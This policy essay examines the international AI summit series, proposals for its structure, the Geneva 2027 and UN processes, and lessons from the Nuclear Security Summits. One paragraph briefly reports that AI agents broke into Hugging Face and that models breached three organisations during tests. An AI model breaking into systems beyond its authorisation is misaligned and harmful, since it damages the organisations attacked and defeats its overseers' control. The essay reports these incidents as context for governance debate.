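Defenders of the later summits can reply that safety work was never meant to stay within the summits. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments said four times that they would work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". Since then, safety institutes have tested models together, scientists have published three editions of their report, and the European Union and California have turned some of the companies' promises into law. On this view, the summits started the specialised work and could then move on to subjects they had neglected.

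A very large summit may also be a poor place to negotiate about frontier AI. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published as the New Delhi summit began, called the summit "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" for a meaningful agreement on governance. The British think tank wanted smaller groups to develop solutions first, then use the large summits to spread them.

Velasco and colleagues were more worried about the broader agenda. They thought a summit could discuss the benefits of advanced AI without losing focus, and cited Seoul as a precedent. But France had also added subjects that are not specific to advanced systems, and they feared this could draw the series into disputes such as the one over regulating social media. In Paris, JD Vance did attack the EU's law on online content.

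Safety work did continue, as the defenders say, and much of it needs laboratories and lawyers more than heads of government. But institutes and scientists cannot agree on behalf of states how much risk is too much. Governments had taken on that task at Seoul, and no other body took it up when the summits dropped it. Some safety efforts outside the summits also proved less secure than they looked. The British and American institutes both removed "safety" from their names, and the United States did not back the 2026 report. Leaders retreated on severe risks in their summit texts, even as the summits covered a wider range of subjects.

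### Safety returns in 2026, mostly elsewhere

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. In September Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for industry coordination on the pace of progress. By mid-September the heads of several technology companies had argued for slowing down so that people could understand the dangers better, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026). If politicians had only been waiting for an alarming event, these developments should have brought them back to frontier safety.

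The agenda did largely move from frontier safety to innovation and impact, but "catastrophic", the strongest word in the Bletchley Declaration, was back in diplomatic use before the attack on Hugging Face. The United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July, five days before the attack began. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), a UN News preview in Global Issues, asked whether AI could benefit everybody without causing such harm.

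Governments became more active in the autumn. According to Gill, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, compared with three in 2017. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the incidents, because 2017 was five years before ChatGPT. Government signatures on specific texts are better evidence. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models.

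France's change of emphasis was the most striking. Bouverot had defended leaving "safety" out of the 2025 summit's title, but in November 2026 President Macron issued his Paris Call on making advanced AI safe. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. He also argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they could sell in a market, which would give a voluntary text some economic force. France still wanted investment, but that did not prevent it from returning to safety once the danger seemed more concrete.

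European Union leaders discussed AI as a separate strategic subject for the first time in Dublin on 13 November. Geoffrey Hinton took part in the session on safety and social effects, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026). Another session, with Mistral's chief executive, covered building European models and depending less on foreign ones. Safety was back on the leaders' agenda alongside competitiveness. The United States and China had also begun their own dialogue on AI that autumn.

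The closest successor to Bletchley took place in Barbados on 23 November. The UN and the Barbadian government called it the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety and expected about 150 participants, roughly as many as Britain had invited in 2023. Head Topics reported that the programme left out military uses, as the earlier summits had, and that one round table covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. A developing country could evidently put safety in a summit's title and still address the concerns that had dominated New Delhi.

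António Guterres used the meeting to call for talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He hoped countries would gain several things from the summit, including comparable assessments, common terms, lessons from serious incidents and the ability to test systems locally (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). He urged them to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

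Bridgetown's achievements were limited. The organisers planned no negotiated text, and Gill said the proposed framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to begin the talks. The companies' message was mixed. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but he also wanted it to spread faster in developing countries.

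The summit series has changed less. In early July Switzerland announced two priorities for Geneva in 2027: prosperity for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI (NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026)). After the incidents it largely kept these priorities, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*). In September Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, still wanted as little regulation as possible, and he welcomed the companies' decision to slow down as a sign that they were protecting themselves against risk (Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026)).

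Members of every group in the lower house of the Swiss parliament have asked for the Geneva summit to centre on extreme risks and produce results that outsiders can verify, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA*. There may still be time to meet these requests. In The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the Swiss president promised continuity with New Delhi but said that his government was still refining the theme.

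## How does the series run without a treaty or a secretariat?

Switzerland's offer to host a summit took about eight months to be confirmed. On 25 June 2025 its cabinet, the Federal Council, said it wanted to host in Geneva in 2027 and told two ministries to prepare with India, according to the Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). By January 2026 the money was available, but the final decision was still to come in New Delhi, according to the Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). On 19 February President Guy Parmelin told a working session of leaders and ministers there that Switzerland was ready, Swissinfo reported. He added that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028.

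The series has no body with the power to choose a host, so it is unclear who made the final decision. Nobody seems to have published a vote or a list of candidates for either year. Earlier handovers were just as informal. South Korea and France volunteered at Bletchley, and India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own.

### From the first draft to the list of endorsers

The host drafts the closing text, often with material from working groups, and sends it to other governments. Their negotiators, known as sherpas, can ask for changes but cannot veto the text, because the host can publish it without unanimous support. A government that dislikes the result can decline to endorse it, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. The host therefore has to judge how much of its draft it can keep without losing an endorsement it wants.

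Most of this bargaining is private, but drafts that circulated inside the European Union show some of its timing. Officials were still changing the Paris text three days before that summit opened, while the New Delhi text was almost final nine days before the leaders met.

Each host publishes the list of endorsers, adds latecomers and keeps its own summit's records. The British government publishes the Bletchley papers and India's Ministry of External Affairs publishes the New Delhi list, while Australia and Canada have reprinted texts from Seoul and Paris. The series does not seem to have an official archive, so anyone comparing the declarations has to collect them from several governments.

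### What the host controls

A host can even use a summit's title to promote its priorities. Swiss officials picked "Geneva AI Summit" because it suited the country's neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). They also wanted to draw attention to international law and fundamental rights, two subjects missing from the New Delhi declaration.

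A host can also use the event to help its own economy. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, told a forum in Bern in September that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). This aim is very different from agreeing on safeguards for frontier AI, but it helps explain why a government would volunteer for the expense and trouble of hosting.

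This freedom has made the summits quick to organise. Britain needed only five months to prepare Bletchley, whereas countries usually negotiate a treaty and then create an organisation with a secretariat to arrange meetings, as they did for the annual United Nations climate conferences. In their memo on the future of the series, Velasco and colleagues also credit the informal model with attracting leaders, since a president or prime minister will put more effort into a summit that reflects national priorities. The leader's involvement then helps the host's sherpa to obtain promises from other governments. A host can also invite a company as easily as a country. Velasco and colleagues claim that the summits strengthened safety teams inside AI companies, though they give no examples.

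The main problems arise after a summit ends. The host's officials move to other work, the next host has to learn the job, and nobody has a duty to check what happened to the promises made at the last summit. The governments' work on severe-risk thresholds lapsed in this way. The International AI Safety Report has continued because Britain, a former host, still provides its secretariat, but this arrangement depends on Britain's goodwill.

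### Five choices about the design

Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo shortly before the Paris summit, after a workshop with people who had organised the earlier ones. Henry de Zoete, one of the main authors, had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley as the prime minister's adviser on AI and was a British sherpa for Seoul. The group therefore knew the procedure well, but some of them also had reason to think highly of the first two summits. The group's members did not all agree with every recommendation.

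The memo sets out several options for each of five parts of the series. The last column of the table compares the memo's advice with what governments have done since.

| Part of the series | Options | Recommendation | Practice since the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bids and a vote; rotation among regions; joint hosts | Bids within a rotation of regions, with a decision two years ahead | Volunteers, with about two years' notice for Geneva and the Emirates |
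| Secretariat | The host's own team; a small core team that serves several summits; a permanent independent office | A small core team | The host's own team |
| Participation | Host's choice; membership by set criteria; core members and guests; open to all | Two tracks | Host's choice, with much longer guest lists |
| Agenda | Host's choice; parallel workstreams; a plan by three successive hosts; an international steering committee | A plan by three successive hosts, with a committee of core countries | Host's choice, with workstreams in Paris and New Delhi |
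| Frequency | Annual, with continuing work in between; about every six months; annual, with an interim meeting | Annual, with an interim meeting | Gaps of 12 and 16 months, and no known interim meeting of a core group |

Most of the recommendations are compromises. A fixed rotation of hosts, as in the G7, is predictable but can give the job to a country that isn't ready. Bidding tests whether a government has the money and commitment, but it favours rich countries. Joint hosts can share the cost, as Britain and South Korea did, but they can also reach a deadlock. The recommended system therefore combines bidding with a rotation of regions.

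They were similarly cautious about a permanent office. It would have the best institutional memory and could track promises, but governments would first have to agree on who would pay for it and where to house it. The OECD, for example, has the staff to do the work, but China is not a member. A small core team would keep the files and contacts from one summit to the next and could grow later if governments found it useful.

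The proposal for setting the agenda is modelled on the European Union, where the three countries that hold the Council presidency in turn write a joint programme for 18 months. This gives officials time to finish work that one presidency started. But a host would have to give up some of its freedom, and a large country could dominate its two partners.

### Two tracks and three hosts

The most important proposal is to divide each summit in two. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, defined in nearly the same way as frontier AI. Its members would be a core group of countries, joined by the leading companies. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI could serve the public interest.

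Applied to Geneva, the proposal would have India, Switzerland and the Emirates, as the previous, current and next hosts, coordinate their summits under a multi-year plan. A committee of Track 1 countries would set the agenda on advanced AI. Ministers and technical experts from those countries would hold an interim meeting to check progress on earlier promises and discuss new scientific findings. Switzerland would choose the subjects for Track 2 and keep the final say over what its summit produced.

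Governments would choose Track 1 members by criteria such as their AI capabilities, experts, regulation and the companies under their jurisdiction. The proposal's provisional list has fifteen countries and the EU. It includes the ten countries that agreed on model testing at Bletchley, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. China would therefore join the kind of discussion from which Britain had excluded it.

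The plan would have let only Track 1 countries bid for a summit. Switzerland is not one of them, so a strict reading would have ruled out Geneva, even though the plan also recommended neutral places that all the major AI powers would be willing to visit. Governments could solve this by letting any country bid while the core group kept control of the agenda on advanced AI.

### Was the advice right?

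The memo was right about the risks of leaving everything to the host, since France neglected unfinished work from Seoul and the larger group in New Delhi reached a weaker agreement.

The claim that regular meetings kept governments and companies accountable was too optimistic. A deadline had little force at the Paris summit because nobody was responsible for checking whether it had been met. The gap between summits has also grown from about six months to nine, then twelve and now sixteen, while developers have continued to release more capable models.

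A committee of core countries would not have prevented the disagreement in Paris. The United States and Britain would both have been members, and the Trump administration might have rejected the agenda as well as the final text. Velasco and colleagues accepted this limit, writing that lasting political will would matter more than any particular design. They also warned that rigid rules could make countries less willing to take part.

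Structure still has some value when political interest is weak, because it can preserve work until interest returns. In the autumn of 2026 several leaders wanted to discuss severe risks again. If a core team had kept up the Seoul work on thresholds, those leaders would have had proposals to consider. Preserving work is a better argument for a small secretariat than the hope that it could persuade an unwilling government.

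The objection that Track 1 would exclude most of the world is harder to answer. Even counting every EU member as represented, more than 150 UN member states would have no seat, and the provisional list includes no country from Africa or Latin America. The paper acknowledges that critics could call such a group elitist, but replies that a small group can reach decisions more easily and that poorer countries already take part in other global institutions. It also proposes reviewing the criteria periodically.

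That reply is convincing for technical work, but less so when governments decide how much risk the public should accept. Under the memo, a country could join Track 1 by developing powerful AI, but not by being especially vulnerable to its misuse. Adding a few members chosen by regional groups would still leave the core small enough to manage.

Hosts also have a practical reason to object. A government pays for a summit partly to promote its own priorities, and the plan would put a committee in charge of the main political subject. Track 2 leaves room for investment announcements and national projects, but a leader may be less keen to host if other countries control the most important session.

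### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

The Geneva summit, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", will take place at the Palexpo conference centre on 21 and 22 June 2027. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss government will accept sponsors but says their money will not affect the agenda or the political results.

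Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, is the government's delegate for the summit. She coordinates the preparations, recruits senior participants and helps develop possible outcomes, while Rösti's ministry leads the official work. Her experience should be useful, since CERN is a permanent scientific organisation that many governments support. But her task is to prepare one summit, and the Swiss plans do not include a body to continue the work afterwards.

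Switzerland wants a more lasting arrangement. In July Rösti said, in NDTV's paraphrase, that the country aimed to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue. The Federal Council has since promised partnerships and initiatives with an effect beyond the summit, but it has not explained how governments would manage them or who would report on progress.

Its diplomats seem wary of creating a central institution. In New Delhi, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to build on existing forums and described his country as a facilitator. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Schneider (2026) compared AI with engines. He argued that no single body governs all engines because countries have developed thousands of technical, legal and social rules for the different machines that use them. He noted that countries have harmonised their rules more for aircraft than for cars,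 which people mostly use locally. Frontier models are more like aircraft, since a model released in one country can be available in many others the same day. His comparison therefore supports common rules for the most capable models, even if other uses of AI need different ones.

People outside the government are asking for more follow-up. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) found that those consulted were clearly frustrated with summits that produce principles without carrying them out. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a separate workshop where participants from five regions gave notably consistent answers about how to fund wider participation and what would make promises meaningful. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), governments, companies, researchers and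 civil society can contribute through "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations. The consultations could improve the agenda, but they would also have to influence the draft text to avoid the problem that civil society groups faced in New Delhi.

No date, theme or budget for the Emirati summit seems to be public yet. The early choice of host at least gives Switzerland a partner that can take on unfinished work. Parmelin said he looked forward to working with the Emirates, which could start the cooperation between successive hosts that the memo recommended. That cooperation would be more reliable if the two governments published a joint plan before the Geneva summit.

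### An overlapping process at the United Nations

The UN now runs its own regular meeting on AI, with the permanent staff and universal membership that the summits lack. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 under a General Assembly resolution, according to Digital Watch's *ITU to host AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva*. More than 170 countries sent representatives and over 4,200 people took part, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

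The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts. Lucia Velasco, the memo's first author, had moved to the UN by October 2025. In Digital Watch's *[Panel Discussion] Global AI Policy Coordination* (2025), she said the panel would assess the evidence for policymakers and the dialogue would let all countries discuss it. Like the summits, both cover only non-military AI.

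The panel presented its first report at the July dialogue. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI and its capabilities. The panel's report overlaps with the International AI Safety Report. Two reports can be useful if the UN panel covers a wider range of countries and subjects while Bengio's group examines general-purpose AI in more detail. If they cover the same evidence, though, officials in small ministries will have twice as much to read, and governments could choose whichever report suits them.

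The memo anticipated some overlap and called for the summits to coordinate their schedules and share information with the UN. Switzerland has done part of this by scheduling the Geneva summit next to AI for Good, an annual event it hosts with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. A delegation with little money could attend both on one trip. Rösti also spoke at the July dialogue, where he asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

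It is still unsettled which forum should do what, even with a shared calendar. The UN dialogue already gives nearly every country a place to discuss access, skills and general principles, so another large meeting on those subjects adds less than it did in 2025. The summits have a stronger case for handling frontier AI, because a host can bring a few leaders and company heads together without waiting for the whole UN to agree. Geneva's broad theme leaves room for such a session, but Switzerland has not yet announced one. The UN has meanwhile begun to hold smaller meetings on safety, including one in Barbados in November 2026.

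## What do the Nuclear Security Summits show?

Governments tried this kind of diplomacy between 2010 and 2016, when they held four summits on nuclear security. The summits had no treaty of their own and ended in non-binding texts. *Nuclear Disarmament Summits* (Davenport, 2024) nevertheless counts more than 935 national pledges and finds that governments had completed or made progress on nearly all of them by early 2018.

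The summits' only aim was to keep terrorists from getting the material for a nuclear bomb. A bomb needs plutonium or *highly enriched uranium* (HEU), and obtaining enough of either is the main obstacle for anyone trying to build one outside a state programme. Armies held these materials, but many civil research reactors and producers of medical isotopes also used HEU. Loukianova, in *Improving Nuclear Security*, cites 16 confirmed cases of illegal possession of plutonium or HEU between 1993 and 2013.

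### A popular president and a selected guest list

In April 2009, three months into his presidency, Barack Obama promised in Prague to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years, a goal that two Harvard researchers had proposed in 2006. He hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington in April 2010. South Korea hosted the second in 2012, the Netherlands the third in 2014 and the United States the last in 2016.

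Laura Holgate, who led the American preparations, recalls in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026) that experts already knew how to protect nuclear material, but governments lacked the political will to take hard and often expensive decisions. Obama's "star power" was meant to supply that will. In *Descending From the Summit* (2016), Tobey reports that confidence in the American president had risen by an average of more than 38 points in 24 countries within a year, so other leaders wanted to be seen with him. Gary Samore, who managed the summits in Obama's first term, told Tobey that their main value was as "an action forcing event", because leaders wanted achievements to display.

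American officials first planned to invite about 20 countries, according to CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*. Forty-seven came to Washington, 38 of them represented by a head of state or government, and the number grew to 53 in 2012. Most had weapons-usable material or nuclear power stations, and the organisers added others to represent different regions. The participants held more than 98 per cent of the world's weapons-usable highly enriched uranium and plutonium. India, Israel and Pakistan attended, although they have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States did not invite Iran or North Korea.

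### House gifts and gift baskets

Each summit began with a *communiqué*, a text that the sherpas negotiated and every participant accepted. It set out common aims in cautious language. For example, it asked states to use less highly enriched uranium "where feasible". Even so, agreement was slow. Several governments wanted stronger wording on nuclear disarmament, and the negotiators finished the 2012 text only days before the leaders met.

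States made their more useful promises outside the communiqué. A *house gift* was a state's pledge about its own conduct, so no other state had to agree to it. American embassies asked for these pledges in advance and offered technical help. Thirty countries brought 67 house gifts to the first summit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. From 2012, groups of willing states also offered *gift baskets*, or joint pledges on a subject such as smuggling or the security of information. They offered 13 in 2012, 14 in 2014 and 21 in 2016.

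At the next summit, states reported what they had done. The reports were voluntary and had no common format, but leaders who had made public pledges had a reason to fulfil them within two years. By the 2012 summit, governments had completed about 80 per cent of their 2010 pledges.

In April 2010, for example, Ukraine promised to remove all the HEU on its territory, half of it by the end of that year. It finished in March 2012, in time for the Seoul summit. The pledge specified an owner, a material, an amount and an early deadline, and the result was easy to state because a country either has HEU or does not. Kazakhstan also promised in 2010 to eliminate its remaining HEU, but it is not on Davenport's list of countries that had done so by August 2017.

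The best gift baskets were equally specific. The one on information security listed 13 voluntary actions, and its organisers published an annex showing which actions each state had completed. Repeated pledges could also change what governments considered normal. Before the summits, a visit from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review a country's nuclear security suggested that the country was doing badly. Such visits became a sign of good practice after many states had requested them.

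The often-quoted count of 935 pledges is uncertain. Tobey, a former American nuclear security official, counts nearly 300 national commitments and says it is sometimes hard to tell a new promise from work already under way. Davenport checked states' reports against public sources and found them honest, but she could not calculate an exact completion rate.

### How much did the summits change?

Tobey writes that during the summit years, 13 countries and Taiwan gave up all their highly enriched uranium (HEU), and more than three tonnes of weapons-usable material went to secure storage in the United States or Russia. A separate American-Russian programme counted 500 tonnes of HEU as about 20,000 warheads, or 25 kilograms each. At that rate, three tonnes would be enough for about 120 warheads. The amount removed was still only roughly 1 per cent of the world's civil stock, which was about 320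 tonnes out of a total stock of about 1,870.

The summits' main legal result was to help bring into force an amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The original 1979 treaty covered material in international transit, and the 2005 amendment extended it to storage and transport inside a country. Ratifications quadrupled after 2009. Thirty summit participants, including the United States, ratified the amendment during the series, and it took effect in May 2016, though the leaders at Seoul had hoped for 2014. The amendment requires countries to set national rules on nuclear security but lets them decide the content of those rules.

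It is harder to say what would have happened without the summits, because the United States had been paying for similar work since the 1990s.

| Result | Before the summits | During the summit years |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that gave up their material | Loukianova: 16 and Taiwan, 1992–2009 | Tobey: 13 and Taiwan (HEU only) |
| Weapons-usable material moved to secure storage | Tobey: nearly 2 tonnes by the end of 2008 | Tobey: more than 3 tonnes |
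| Research reactors converted from HEU to safer fuel | Tobey: 18 in the five years before 2009 | Tobey: 9 from 2009 to 2014 |

Roughly two countries a year gave up their material during the summit years, instead of one. The figures are not fully comparable because both include Taiwan. The rate of reactor conversions halved, partly because the remaining reactors were technically difficult to convert and more reactors were closing instead.

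Some of the credit claimed for the summits belongs to older programmes. The Arms Control Association lists the conversion of 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium into reactor fuel among the accomplishments of the 2014 summit, but Russia had already processed nearly 400 tonnes by the end of 2008. The summits mostly sped up work that was already planned. Many reactor conversions and removals were ready in 2010 but lacked final approval, and a deadline for presidents and prime ministers helped to get it. The ratifications are probably the best evidence of the summits' influence, because ratifying a treaty requires attention from a government's own politicians but no help from American engineers.

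### Uninvited states, Russia and military stocks

Countries that were not invited resented it. Bulgaria wanted to attend the first summit but could not. After the summits ended, the participants opened 11 gift baskets to all IAEA members, but by mid-2021 ten had attracted only one to three new states each, mostly other summit participants. Rafael Grossi, then a senior IAEA official, explained in 2016 that some delegations objected to taking "instructions from a club of 53 nations". CSIS thinks the organisers could have invited more countries without losing much, because the most substantial promises did not depend on consensus.

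Russia, the largest holder of nuclear material, announced in 2014 that it would not help prepare the final summit, and it did not attend in 2016. Its official reason was that it doubted another meeting would add anything, but Loukianova considers the crisis over Ukraine a better explanation. Russia also complained that the organisers suppressed dissent, and the series was so closely associated with Obama that his poor relationship with Vladimir Putin harmed it. The United States had offered to let Russia host the second summit, which might have made the series look less American, but Russia did not host it.

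The summits also did little about military stocks, which made up about 83 per cent of all weapons-usable material. The first communiqué acknowledged that states must secure the material in their weapons too, but secrecy kept most military material out of the pledges and reports. The leaders worked mainly on the smaller civilian stocks, where they were more willing to let others see their work.

In 2016 the leaders handed the work to five existing bodies: the UN, the IAEA, Interpol and two coalitions against the spread of dangerous weapons. Each received an action plan, and the plans contained 137 commitments in total. Forty countries also formed a contact group of senior officials to meet at least once a year. The results have been uneven. Davenport credits Interpol with significant work against smuggling but found that the UN plan had achieved relatively little. The United States kept bringing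 house gifts to the IAEA's conferences, but few other countries did. At the 2024 conference, delegations could not agree on a final statement.

Interest had begun to fade before the handover. Weeks before the last summit, Obama himself proposed cutting American spending on nuclear security cooperation by 24 per cent. An existing organisation can continue the work, but its members may not give it money or attention once their leaders stop meeting.

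### Five differences from the AI summits

The hosts of the nuclear summits kept the same aim for six years. South Korea added power station safety and radioactive sources, which could be used in a "dirty bomb", to the agenda, but Ukraine could still report in 2012 on what it had promised in 2010. The hosts of the AI summits have changed the subject, so governments that had promised work on severe-risk thresholds at the AI summit in Seoul were not asked for it in Paris. In *What AI Summits Are For*, Leicht argues that AI now affects too many areas of politics for any single-issue forum. That is a good argument against expecting one summit to govern all of AI, but governments could still reserve a regular session for frontier AI.

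Uranium can also be weighed, and CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, points out that removing it from a country reduces risk permanently because no thief can then steal it there. Copies of an AI model can survive after a company deletes it, and there is no agreed unit for measuring dangerous capabilities. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to a countable material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, inspectors could use the hardware to verify limits on very large training runs, and that most of the difficulties would resemble ones arms control has already overcome. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that inspectors may also need access to code and data centres. But counting chips would not show whether a finished model would help someone make a weapon. For now, countable AI pledges would have to be about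 actions, such as completing tests or publishing frameworks.

The third difference is who controls the dangerous material or technology. Private companies own many nuclear facilities and held their own meetings alongside the nuclear summits, but the promises came from governments that could regulate them. At the Seoul AI summit, the companies themselves promised to publish safety frameworks, and their home governments took no responsibility for the result. Governments could take on that responsibility through house gifts. France, for example, could pledge that Mistral would publish its framework by a certain date, and the United Arab Emirates could do the same for the Technology Innovation Institute. Countries without a frontier developer could still promise to set up a testing team or a system for reporting incidents.

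The nuclear summits could also rely on existing organisations. The AI summits had to help create theirs, including the safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report, as GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* describes. None of these has the IAEA's inspectors or nearly universal membership. The G7 has a reporting scheme for AI companies, but its leaders did not mention it in their 2026 texts, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The AI series has no secretariat of its own, which would make it even harder to hand over unfinished work.

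Commercial rivalry is the most serious difference. Tobey explains that a state that guards its uranium better is somewhat safer even if nobody else acts, and loses almost nothing to its competitors. He contrasts this with arms control, trade and carbon emissions, where acting alone can put a state at a disadvantage. Frontier AI is more like those cases, and Anthropic gave this sort of reason for weakening its promise to pause. Peer pressure at a summit is unlikely to outweigh the fear of falling behind competitors.

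### Which methods could AI governments copy?

House gifts suit safety measures that put a country or company at little disadvantage in the AI race, such as publishing test results, reporting incidents and protecting model weights from theft. Egel (2016), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, noted that countries had made their 2015 Paris climate pledges in a similar way, but she was unsure whether the method could produce sustained effort or only the easiest actions. For AI, even the easiest actions would still help, because some companies have not taken them.

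A promise to pause AI development would need a different design. Governments could write a gift basket that takes effect only once all the countries with leading developers have joined, so that no company has to stop alone. They would also need a way to check that the others had stopped. Self-reporting would not be enough, because a country that kept its promise could lose out to a rival that lied, a risk Ukraine did not face when it was honest about its uranium.

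Dated pledges and progress reports are the easiest part of the Nuclear Security Summits for AI summits to copy. AI summits already produce announcements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the summits as a "hook" for states that have something to announce, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, named its first director around the time of Bletchley. But governments do not have to report back on what they announce. Before Seoul, GovAI suggested a modest version of such reporting in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, in which organisers would invite companies to bring updated reports on their safety practices and commitments.

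At the Geneva summit in 2027, Switzerland could ask each government for one or two pledges, each with a date and a named official, and agree with the Emirates to put reports on them on the agenda for 2028. A common form would make the reports easier to compare than those from the nuclear summits, and a published table like the annex on information security would show what each government had done. Switzerland should open the pledges to every country from the start, so that states that don't attend have less reason to reject them later.
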